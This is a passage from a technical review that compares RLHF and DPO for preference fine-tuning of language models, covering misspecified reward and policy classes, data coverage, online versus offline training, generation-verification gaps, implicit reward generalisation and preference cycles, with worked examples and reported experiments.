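Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model either on UltraFeedback or on part of the benchmark used for testing. AuxDPO ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. They also had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. It scored 25.4% before this training. Training on UltraFeedback raised the score to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO, while training on MMLU-Pro questions raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

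These gains are large, but they may not come from correcting misspecification. A dataset of 64,000 pairs contains 128,000 responses, while the model has eight billion parameters. If the gradients for those responses are linearly independent, which is plausible with so many parameters, only δ = 0 satisfies the condition exactly, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty on each batch and keep δ from shrinking to zero. The δ values may then act as regularisation by taking over part of each margin. The tests did not include RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO moved the models closer to the RLHF solution. AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, which fits the theory better.

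### When the reward model is limited too

In Gopalan and colleagues' comparison, RLHF's reward model can represent the true reward. Shi and colleagues also consider reward models that cannot represent it. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measure success by the KL-regularised objective under the true reward.

| Reward class | Policy class | RLHF against offline DPO | Effect of online DPO |
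|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Equal, both optimal | Same optimum |
| Adequate | Limited | RLHF is at least as good | May not close the gap |
| Limited | Adequate | DPO is at least as good | Offline DPO is already optimal |
| Limited | Limited, with the same rewards | Equal | Can beat both |
| Limited | Limited, with different rewards | Either can win | Depends on the case |

**Only the policy is limited.** RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available. Shi and colleagues show a gap between RLHF and DPO using the same one-parameter policies as above, with θ between −2 and 2, β = 1, and rewards of 12, 12 and 0. The policy can make response 3 rare only by strongly favouring one of the other two. RLHF does this, since responses 1 and 2 have the same high reward, and its objective rises from 8.0 to 9.9. DPO stays at the uniform policy because favouring either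 response would contradict the labels, which show no preference between them.

Fresh samples do not help in this example. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO also stays at the uniform policy when it uses PILAF, a sampling scheme that chooses pairs so that online DPO's updates approximate those of RLHF. The approximation is good when the implicit rewards are already close to the true ones, but it gets worse as the rewards become larger.

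**Only the reward model is limited.** Now the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must score response 3 halfway between the other two. If the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0, the best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score. RLHF then keeps the policy equal to the reference model, and its objective stays at 0.67. DPO doesn't have this restriction, so it reaches the optimum of 0.76.

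**Both are limited.** If the explicit and implicit rewards come from the same set of functions, RLHF and offline DPO reach the same compromise between the pairs. Online DPO can do better because it changes how much weight each pair gets. Shi and colleagues set the rewards to 24, 12 and 0 and again restrict θ to between −2 and 2. Response 1 is the best, but fitting the comparisons of 2 with 3 lowers θ. With a fixed dataset of equally common pairs, both methods stop at about θ = 0.76, where the objective is 15.6. There, the policy would produce a pair of 2 and 3 less than a quarter as often as a pair of 1 and 3. Online DPO therefore gives the unhelpful pair less and less weight, and reaches θ = 2 with an objective of 20.3. RLHF also samples new responses, but it scores them with a reward model that already reflects the compromise on the old pairs.

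If the two sets of rewards differ, a more expressive reward model usually helps RLHF, but Shi and colleagues construct a case where it makes the final policy worse. This proves that the reversal is possible, but the loss is only about 0.000005, which is too small to suggest that it matters.

Shi and colleagues also tested these cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using online DPO and a separate harmlessness model as the true reward. To limit the policy, they froze half of its layers. To limit the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the policy was limited. DPO did better when only the reward model was limited and when both were, and they attribute the latter result to an especially weak reward model. In the runs with an adequate reward model, they gave RLHF the true reward itself, which removed any error from learning the reward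 and makes RLHF look better than it would in practice.

Shi and colleagues also say DPO beat PPO in the film-review experiment because the reward model was weak, but PPO did worse than DPO even with the true reward.

### Which class is more likely to be too small?

Shi and colleagues argue that, at a given size, the policy is more likely than the reward model to be misspecified. A reward model only has to score the finished response, whereas a policy has to choose each token in light of everything that might follow. For a response with two tokens, a and then b, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of a by exp(q\*(a)/β), up to normalisation, where:

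q\*(a) = β log E[ exp( r(a, b) / β ) ], with b sampled from the reference model after a

Even if the reward is simple, q\* can be complicated, because it combines the reward with the reference model's behaviour. In a long response, this calculation repeats at every token. This suggests that the more common case is an adequate reward model with a limited policy, which favours RLHF.

However, Yang and colleagues expect the approximation error to be small for overparameterised networks, which have far more parameters than training examples. This is plausible for the margins on the training pairs, especially when developers train all of a large model's parameters. It is less certain for new prompts, since a network that can fit 64,000 pairs may still be unable to represent the optimal policy everywhere. This limitation is much more likely when developers train only a small adapter or a few layers.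 When they train all the parameters, the larger problem is probably that many different policies fit the pairs equally well.

### When comparisons are scarce

The same difference between r and q\* can matter even if both classes are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward model can learn from fewer comparisons than DPO. Each response has two tokens, each described by d features. The reward for the first token depends on only k of these features. The reward for the second token also depends on the first token, through a combination of many features.

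The reward model scores the two tokens separately. The features of the second token include its dependence on the first, so the reward model only has to find the k features that matter for the first token. The policy has to choose the first token before the second is generated, so its score for the first token must also include the expected benefit of the second. That adds a dense combination of features to the sparse one, so the policy has to estimate about d numbers instead of k.

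Shi and colleagues measure the average squared error in the predicted reward differences on the dataset. With n comparisons, and ignoring constants, they prove that:

- a reward estimator that may use at most k features has an error of at most k log d / n
- a reward estimator with a penalty that favours few features has an error of at most √(k log d / n)
- DPO has an error of at least d / n, once n is at least of order d², up to logarithmic factors

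With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 69, so the estimator restricted to k features could need about 14 times fewer comparisons than DPO. But finding the best set of k features is computationally hard in general. The penalised estimator is practical, but with ten million comparisons its bound is 0.0026, compared with 0.0001 for DPO. Its bound is smaller than d/n only when n is below about d² / (k log d). The lower bound for DPO does not apply in that range, so an advantage over DPO is proven only for the estimator that is hard to compute.

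Ordinary reward models minimise the Bradley-Terry loss and use neither estimator, so they would benefit only if neural network training favours simple rewards. The benefit also depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite work in which a reward model with frozen features remained effective when it used 4.2% to 7.5% of them. For a model with 4,096 features, d would then be only about 1.6 to 2.9 times as large as k log d.

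The theorem covers two-token responses, and Shi and colleagues say it doesn't extend directly to longer ones. Their experiment somewhat supports the broader idea. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, either as a reward model or with DPO. As the number of comparisons fell, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit one on both general preferences and safety.

### When responses are missing from the data

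*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the response space the data must cover for each method, assuming that the pairs come from the reference model.

For DPO they need global coverage, which is a constant C such that, for every possible policy and response:

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

Global coverage means that no policy gives a response more than C times the probability the reference model gives it. Since a policy could put all its probability on one response, the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. RLHF needs only local coverage, which applies the same limit only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. In both cases, the trained policy falls short of the best value of the KL-regularised objective by at most order C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the learned reward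 on the reference model's responses. The local C is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

Their counterexample again has three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0. Suppose the first two both have a reward of 0, β = 0.1, and DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.1 for both. Their probabilities then fall from 0.5 to 0.5 × e^(−1), or 0.18 each, and the remaining 63% goes to the third response. The margin between the first two is still right, so the DPO loss is as low as it can be. But the policy gives a positive probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference model, so its KL divergence is infinite and its RLHF objective is minus infinity.

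RLHF avoids this if its reward model gives only finite scores, because any positive probability on the third response would bring an infinite penalty that no finite reward could offset. Song and colleagues prove that if every score lies between −R and R, the KL divergence of RLHF's policy is at most 2R/β. They consider the assumption realistic because developers commonly clip or normalise rewards. DPO has no similar limit, since the log-ratio can become arbitrarily large on responses outside the data. The result is compatible with the proof by Swamy and colleagues that matching reward and policy classes give the same policy, because a reward model with bounded scores does not match a policy class with unbounded log-ratios.

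DPO's guarantee requires both global coverage and accurate rewards. Gopalan and colleagues point out that DPO fails in their example even though the uniform starting policy has global coverage with C = 3. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' guarantee, which depends on ε, because no policy in the example can make ε small.

A real language model satisfies global coverage only technically. Its softmax outputs give every response some probability, but C must be at least as large as the number of possible responses, so DPO's guarantee is too loose to be useful. RLHF's guarantee is also weak at typical settings. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, which allows a policy to make one response nearly 500 million times as likely as before.

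The counterexample also becomes milder if no probability is exactly zero. If the reference model writes the third response once in a million times, a dataset of ordinary size will probably not include it. A policy that writes it 10% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 1.1, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.11. In practice, the divergence is therefore less of a danger than the possibility that DPO may raise the probability of a bad response that nobody has judged. RLHF's KL penalty gives only limited protection here, so its reward model has to score the unseen response sensibly.

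Training a network on the responses in the data also affects the probabilities it gives to unseen responses, because the two share features. Song and colleagues give an example in which shared features let DPO raise the probability of the best response, even though that response never appears in the data. Without shared features, DPO can mistakenly raise the probability of a poor response. For language models, it is more plausible that the data cover the relevant features than that they cover every text.

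Song and colleagues tested the KL part of their explanation with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it on fresh, unlabeled samples from the policy. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44% to 51%. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42% to 46%. The penalty therefore helps without any new information about preferences. HyPO's win rate was still lower than published results for PPO in a similar set-up, so the penalty may not account for all of PPO's advantage.

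New labels can help further, because a better policy produces more informative pairs, which in turn improve the next policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies this for a class of policies that share a fixed set of features and includes the optimal policy. It measures coverage with a constant C, which is larger when the sampled responses vary less along the features that matter. In the worst case, if a method learns only from n comparisons of the starting policy's responses, its error shrinks no faster than √(C/n), so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Online DPO reduces its error by a constant factor in each round, provided that each batch is large enough.

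Kim and colleagues also describe a sampling design that reaches the target in two rounds regardless of the starting policy's coverage. Choosing informative pairs can thus replace many rounds of sampling from the current policy. Both results assume that every new pair gets a label based on people's true preferences. Standard RLHF instead scores its new responses with a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so this theory explains the advantage of online DPO with new labels better than that of RLHF.

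## Why does the route through a reward model often give better results?

In most experiments, a policy improves more by training on its own responses, scored by a reward model, than by offline DPO on the original comparison pairs. This needs explaining because a reward model trained only on those pairs can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do. Scoring fresh samples from the policy adds none either, because nobody asks people about those samples. Processing data can lose information about its source but can't create any, a result called the data processing inequality. DPO uses the pairs directly, so by this reasoning it should do at least as well as RLHF.

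The inequality limits the information in the data, but it doesn't determine how much of that information a network will learn from limited data and training. A reward model might make some of it easier to learn, and fresh samples might help separately from this effect.

### The comparisons of 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama 2 7B on 170,000 comparisons of dialogue responses. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response to offline DPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties. PPO's lead narrowed to 36% against 28% when they used iterative DPO, which is online DPO in rounds, with labels from a reward model.

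On a safety dataset, offline DPO produced safe responses 72% of the time, while PPO from the same starting model reached 99.6%. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%, but its responses were much less helpful than PPO's.

PPO's results depended heavily on its settings. With small batches, it cut a 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches, normalised advantages and a slowly updated reference model raised the score to 44.4%. Poor tuning may therefore explain some of the earlier results that favoured DPO, but it doesn't explain the gap in dialogue, where a separate reward model rated even untuned PPO higher than DPO.

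The largest differences were on programming contests, where PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems and offline DPO solved none. But PPO's reward there came from running each program on test cases, so every fresh sample provided new information. This result therefore doesn't help explain why going through a reward model often works better.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used IPO's loss for both online and offline training so that the algorithm would be the same. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, instead of people, labelled the data and judged the results. The policies and the learned preference model had 770 million parameters. On four datasets, online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its peak win rate was always higher.

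They then saved every response and label from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. Even with the same data, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the datasets. On the fourth, which came from Chatbot Arena, it nearly matched the online policy. Performance didn't suffer when they shuffled the data a little, but it fell considerably when they shuffled it a lot. So the value of a pair seems to depend on whether the policy is currently likely to produce those responses.

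Better responses didn't close the gap between offline and online training. Tang and colleagues built a dataset from the responses of fully trained online policies, but offline training on it improved only slightly on the supervised model. Training on responses similar to the starting policy's own worked better.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when fresh samples matter. They varied how many responses a policy generated at a time, because with larger batches, more of the updates use responses from an outdated policy. Fresher samples led to faster learning and higher rewards in a task where the reward favoured very short responses, which the reference model rarely wrote. They made almost no difference in a task where the reward favoured responses close to the average length, which the reference model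 already wrote often.

Fresher samples also sped up learning in a small artificial task where the training algorithm had access to the exact reward, so at least part of their benefit doesn't come from having a better reward model.

### How much of the gap comes from the reward model?

Iterative DPO adds both a reward model and fresh samples, so its advantage could come from either. To separate the two, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) added a reward model to offline DPO in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They trained the reward model on the same comparisons as the policy, starting from the same supervised model. Their method, DP3O, replaces each label with a weighted average of that label and the reward model's probability. If a labeler preferred A and the reward model gives A a 70% chance of winning, equal weights set the target at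 85%, compared with 100% in ordinary DPO.

The experiment used Pythia-2.8B and dialogue data, with a larger reward model in place of people. The table gives the average of the win rates against the starting model and against the chosen responses in the dataset. In the noisy conditions, the researchers flipped a share of the labels.

| Method | Reward model | Fresh samples | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
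|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | no | no | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | yes | no | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | yes | yes | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, adding the reward model closed about half the gap without any new responses. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O's performance as comparable to iterative DPO's, but their figures don't explain the other half of the gap. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO.

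Softer labels alone can't explain DP3O's gain. Two methods that soften every label by a constant amount did worse than ordinary DPO on the clean data, with average win rates of 54.7% and 58.3%. Taking the probabilities from a DPO model's implicit reward instead of an explicit reward model also gave worse results.

The advantage of iterative DPO reversed when 45% of the labels were flipped. This method uses the reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses, then treats that ranking as certain. If the reward model has learned little, the policy trains on the reward model's mistakes as if they were correct. DP3O also uses the unreliable reward model, but it keeps the model's probabilities, which show how uncertain the ranking is.

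The rest of the gap may come from the fresh samples. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), updates on the current policy's own responses can expose ranking errors that do not appear in fixed pairs.

### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues ran the most detailed tests. Their theorems imply that RLHF and DPO should return the same policy when their reward and policy classes match. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons, and GPT-4o judged the results. They could use the same loss and optimiser for offline and online training because, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes, DPO does not depend on how its responses were generated.

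For the online runs, they trained a reward model on the human comparisons, starting from the same supervised model as the policy. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model ranked them. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries became the chosen and rejected responses. Everything else stayed the same, including the number of updates.

Online DPO won by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed roughly constant as Swamy and colleagues reduced the number of human comparisons. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the original pairs did.

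"Online" is used unusually here, because the researchers sampled all the summaries once, from the policy at the start of the run, to save computing power. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains research agents, uses nearly the same procedure and calls it offline. Because the samples were never updated, the continual updating that mattered in Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment can't explain this gap.

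The reward model also ranks the same two summaries the same way every time, while two people may disagree about them. No finite margin then minimizes DPO's loss, as with unanimous human labels, and only the limited training keeps the policy near its starting point. So this version of online DPO doesn't have the same optimum as RLHF with the same reward model, and part of its advantage could come from training on consistent, widely separated pairs.

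### Five explanations that Swamy and colleagues reject

Fresh samples might be valuable in themselves, as Tang and colleagues concluded. Swamy and colleagues reply that the samples contain no new human judgements, and that one could in theory compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling. This shows that fresh samples are unnecessary in principle, but they could still help a network with limited training.

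Another possibility is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model on responses outside the data. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to address this, but it closed only part of the gap. The gap also remained in the summarisation experiments, where the offline and online runs used the same form of regularisation.

Online training might instead be an easier optimisation problem. The optimiser and number of updates were the same, so any difference in difficulty would have to come from the data. Redundant data can make a solution easier to find, much as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier even if it already has only one solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding fresh summaries of other posts, which nearly tripled the online training set but barely changed the win rate.

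A fourth explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, so the researchers tested this explanation on a narrower dataset, built from the supervised model's own summaries and labeled by GPT-4o. Online training still improved the offline DPO policy, which counts against the explanation.

But when online training started from the supervised model, it only matched offline DPO. The original gap disappeared once both methods learned from the supervised model's own summaries, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training works better on responses close to those of the starting policy. The change of labeler could also have helped offline DPO, since GPT-4o was both the new labeler and the judge.

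The fifth explanation is that explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues compared an explicit reward model with DPO's implicit reward and a version of it without a reference model. The explicit model chose better summaries than the other two in best-of-n sampling. It also predicted human choices most accurately on held-out pairs similar to its training data, where DPO's implicit reward did worst. The advantage therefore isn't limited to unfamiliar responses, and it still needs an explanation.

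### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation, the generation-verification gap. In many tasks, it is easier to check an answer than to produce one. Checking that 8,633 = 89 × 97 takes one multiplication, but finding the two factors takes a search. A reward model for this task has to learn to multiply, while a policy has to learn to factorise.

The explanation also assumes that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. The comparisons may then be enough to learn a good reward model but not a good policy. Once the reward model is trained, finding a policy that scores well takes more computing power but no more labels. In effect, RLHF searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all the policies the network can represent. RLHF's advantage comes from the network's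 tendency to learn simple rewards, not from extra information in the data, so it doesn't violate the data processing inequality.

A reward model that starts from the same network as the policy can represent equally complicated functions, so the argument depends on that tendency. Swamy and colleagues cite other research for it and don't test it directly. They do show that judging summaries takes little capacity. In best-of-n sampling, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one the same size, and a much larger one had no clear benefit. This experiment doesn't measure how hard it is to write the summaries.

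*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a robotics paper, cites a theorem about how much data imitation learning needs. When a policy learns by imitating n demonstrations from varied experts, its reward can fall short by an amount proportional to 1/√n, while the error of a model that learns to score actions shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 100 times as much data, the scoring error would fall by a factor of 100, but the policy's shortfall would fall by a factor of only 10. Imitation is a different problem from learning from comparisons, so the theorem supports using a reward model by analogy. Shi and colleagues' two-token example shows that a similar difference can arise with comparisons if the reward is sparse.

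Swamy and colleagues derived two predictions from their explanation. One was that the advantage of online training should vanish for very short responses. A policy that writes a single token has no later tokens to plan for, so it can favour the tokens with the highest rewards. To test this, they repeated the experiment with two-word summaries, and online training improved on offline DPO by only about one percentage point.

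The other prediction was that the advantage should vanish if the reward is as complicated as the best policy. They tested this with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words in a summary also appear, in the same order, in a reference summary. To score a summary, a reward model would need to contain the reference summary, and a policy that contained it could just copy it. Online training gave no improvement. An extra pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

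Both predictions were correct, but other explanations could account for the results. The reward model had no access to the reference summaries, so it probably predicted ROUGE-L poorly, and labels from a poor reward model wouldn't help under any of the explanations. In the two-word experiment, many of a policy's 25 samples were probably identical, which would leave little difference between the best and worst samples.

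Swamy and colleagues' explanation also implies that the gap should close with unlimited comparisons. The gap stayed constant over the range they tested, and they suggest that learning a good policy directly would take far more data than they had. This result is equally consistent with explanations in which more data would never close the gap.

### Judging without being able to write

A DPO model's implicit reward comes from the same probabilities that it uses to write. Even so, the model can learn to recognise good responses without first learning to write them, as Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

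In one experiment, Pythia-1B was trained to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general. In each training pair, the chosen response was a valid cycle and the rejected response wasn't. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. Yet the model with the implicit reward wrote no correct cycles, even for the networks in its training data.

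The closed-form optimal policy can rank responses perfectly and still rarely write a correct one. Suppose correct responses have a reward of δ and all others have a reward of 0. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β) / Z, where Z is at least 1. Its implicit reward is δ higher for every correct response than for every wrong one, but it writes correct responses at most exp(δ/β) times as often as the reference model. If δ and β are both 0.1, that factor is about 2.7. If the reference model finds a cycle once in a billion attempts, the optimal policy finds one fewer than three times in a billion.

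A network could rank the routes without planning ahead. It could generate them exactly as before, then, at the last point, lower the probability of ending the response if the route isn't a valid cycle. By then the whole route is visible, so the network only has to check it.

### Sensitivity to particular words

If having to generate text doesn't make implicit rewards less accurate, something else must. Razin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to how training on one pair of responses changes the rewards of other responses. They assume that the network's hidden representations, the lists of numbers that encode a text, stay fixed and only the final layer changes.

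For an explicit reward model, one update changes the reward of a new response y in proportion to:

h(y) · ( h(chosen) − h(rejected) )

Here h is the hidden representation of the prompt and the whole response. If y has a representation similar to that of the chosen response, its reward rises, even if the two share no words.

For an implicit reward, the update compares every token in y with every token in the training pair. Each comparison has a weight that depends on the hidden representations of the text before the two tokens, and on this coefficient:

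[1 if the tokens are identical, otherwise 0] − P(new token in the old context) − P(old token in the new context) + overlap

The "old" token and context come from the training pair, and the "new" ones come from y. The overlap is the product of each token's probabilities of coming next in the two contexts, summed over the vocabulary. The coefficient is positive if the old and new tokens are identical. It tends to be negative if they differ but each would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms often do.

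Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the training pair has "Yes" as the preferred response and "No" as the rejected one. Each response is one token, and the hidden representations are (1, 0) for "Yes", (0.9, 0.1) for "Sure", (0, 1) for "No" and (0.1, 0.9) for "Nope". The last two columns show how one update changes the rewards, up to a constant factor in each column.

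| Response | Probability before the update | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | 0.3 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Sure | 0.3 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| No (rejected) | 0.2 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Nope | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

The explicit reward model has also learned to prefer "Sure" to "Nope", but the implicit reward of both words has fallen by the same amount, so training has not made it favor either one. Razin and colleagues prove that, throughout training, the implicit reward ranks pairs of one-token responses that never appear in the data with 50% accuracy. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the hidden representations separate good responses from bad ones.

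They then tested longer responses and trained the whole network. In one experiment, the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Accuracy that far below 50% means training had pushed the rewards of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

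The effect was smaller with realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either general chat or mathematics, then measured how often each kind of reward ranked pairs correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat data, paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
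| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models did better than implicit ones when the wording changed but the subject didn't. Razin and colleagues argue that even ordinary held-out chat data tests this, because it resembles the training data in meaning but not in exact wording.

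Explicit reward models don't always generalise better. When models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, implicit rewards did ten points better than explicit ones, and sensitivity to particular words doesn't explain this result. Neither removing the reference model from the implicit reward nor training the explicit reward model on the representations of every token in the response accounted for the gap between the two kinds of reward.

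Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that implicit rewards also memorise more easily than explicit ones. They trained both kinds of reward on randomly flipped labels, using the same network and optimisation. The implicit reward learned every random label, while the explicit reward model did no better than chance. An implicit reward adds up a separate term for every token, so it can fit an individual pair in many more ways than an explicit reward model, which has a single output.

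A policy that ranks responses more accurately doesn't necessarily write better ones. When Tang and colleagues used their policies to classify pairs from the original dataset, the offline policies were right about 60% to 70% of the time. The online policies were right less than half the time but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate. An accurate explicit reward model seems to help because it labels the data the policy learns from, so the policy doesn't have to rank responses accurately itself.

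### Do the two explanations conflict?

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is about how many comparisons a network needs, while the proof by Razin and colleagues is about what an implicit reward can represent. A model may be able to judge responses well without writing them well, and still need more comparisons to learn to judge them. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment can't settle whether it does, because both kinds of reward had enough data to score close to 100%. Razin and colleagues accept that generation-verification gaps may be why RLHF often produces better policies than DPO.

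The papers give conflicting explanations of why explicit reward models rank responses more accurately. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the same gap between checking and finding, arguing that an implicit reward has to learn something as complicated as a policy. But checking a Hamiltonian cycle is far easier than finding one, and the implicit reward was slightly more accurate on that task. Sensitivity to particular words also predicts which changes in the test data hurt implicit rewards most, so it is the better-supported explanation of their lower accuracy on chat.

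Very short responses could help to decide which of the two explanations better accounts for the quality of the policies. Swamy and colleagues expect the reward model to bring no advantage on such responses, whereas the proof about unseen words gives explicit rewards a clear advantage even for one-token responses. The gain on two-word summaries was small, which favours Swamy and colleagues. However, the proof covers only words missing from the training data, and most of the words in those summaries had probably appeared in the 93,000 training pairs.

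Neither explanation accounts for why performance fell when Tang and colleagues shuffled the data. The same model had labelled the same responses in both runs, so the loss must have come from the order in which the policy saw them.

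## What do the methods learn when no reward function fits people's preferences?

RLHF and DPO both rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single reward. If people's preferences don't fit that model, an error remains even with unlimited data and a perfect network. The two methods can still share an optimum, but that optimum may no longer be what people want.

### The triangle test

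For any three responses, the differences in reward must cancel around the triangle:

( r(A) − r(B) ) + ( r(B) − r(C) ) + ( r(C) − r(A) ) = 0

Under Bradley-Terry, each difference equals the log-odds that people prefer the first response to the second. Wills and colleagues call the sum of the three log-odds the curl. They prove that preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly when the curl is zero for almost every triple of responses. In this table, log-odds of 1 mean that 73% of people prefer the first response.

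| Preferences | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, with rewards 2, 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Cycle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Consistent order, wrong strengths | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the cycle, most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no ranking fits. In the last row, majority preferences follow the order A, B, C, but A beats C only 73% of the time, while Bradley-Terry requires 88%.

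If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit to the cycle gives all the responses the same reward. It therefore predicts 50% for every pair, and its average loss is 0.111 above the lowest possible. For the consistent order, the best fit sets the rewards of neighbouring responses 0.68 apart, which predicts 66% for those pairs and 80% for A against C. This fit ranks the responses correctly, and its average loss is only 0.011 above the lowest possible.

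Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl as the average squared curl over random triples. They prove that DPO's lowest achievable excess loss is at most the sum of two terms, one for the limits of the network and one equal to 1/24 of the triangle-curl. A larger network can make the first term as small as desired but doesn't change the second. They also prove a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl if the network's scores are bounded and people's choices are never close to unanimous. An explicit reward model minimises the same loss, so more capacity doesn't reduce its triangle-curl term either.

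Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that more detailed features can even increase the excess loss. They split this loss into information that the features discard and contradictions that no reward can fit. Suppose the features can't distinguish A from C in the cycle above. B then wins half its comparisons with the merged response, and the contradiction disappears. It returns once the features are detailed enough to separate A from C. In experiments on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

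But adding detail can't raise the total if the fit is exact, because a reward model could ignore the extra features. In the cycle, the loss is 0.111 above the minimum with or without the merger. So the increase in the experiments probably came from imperfect fitting.

### How common are such preferences?

A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. If three people rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward function can reproduce the majority's choice on every pair if and only if there are no cycles. This condition is weaker than the triangle test because it ignores how strong the preferences are.

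They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, if each labeler's ranking is drawn at random from a distribution in a broad class. When three labelers rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18, but a longer list contains many more triples that could form one. Real labelers agree more than random ones do, and we can't infer much about how many training pairs belong to cycles from the existence of one cycle among thousands of responses.

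There is little evidence from real data about preference cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed cycles from existing ratings, rather than looking for natural ones, by switching criteria from one pair to the next, for example from honesty to helpfulness. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles from preference data improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and concludes that most of the cycles were noise. The improvements don't establish this, because removing genuine cycles could also help a method that can't represent them.

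Noise can also be systematic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. A reward model trained on the full data would learn those annotators' bias along with everyone else's preferences.

### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers

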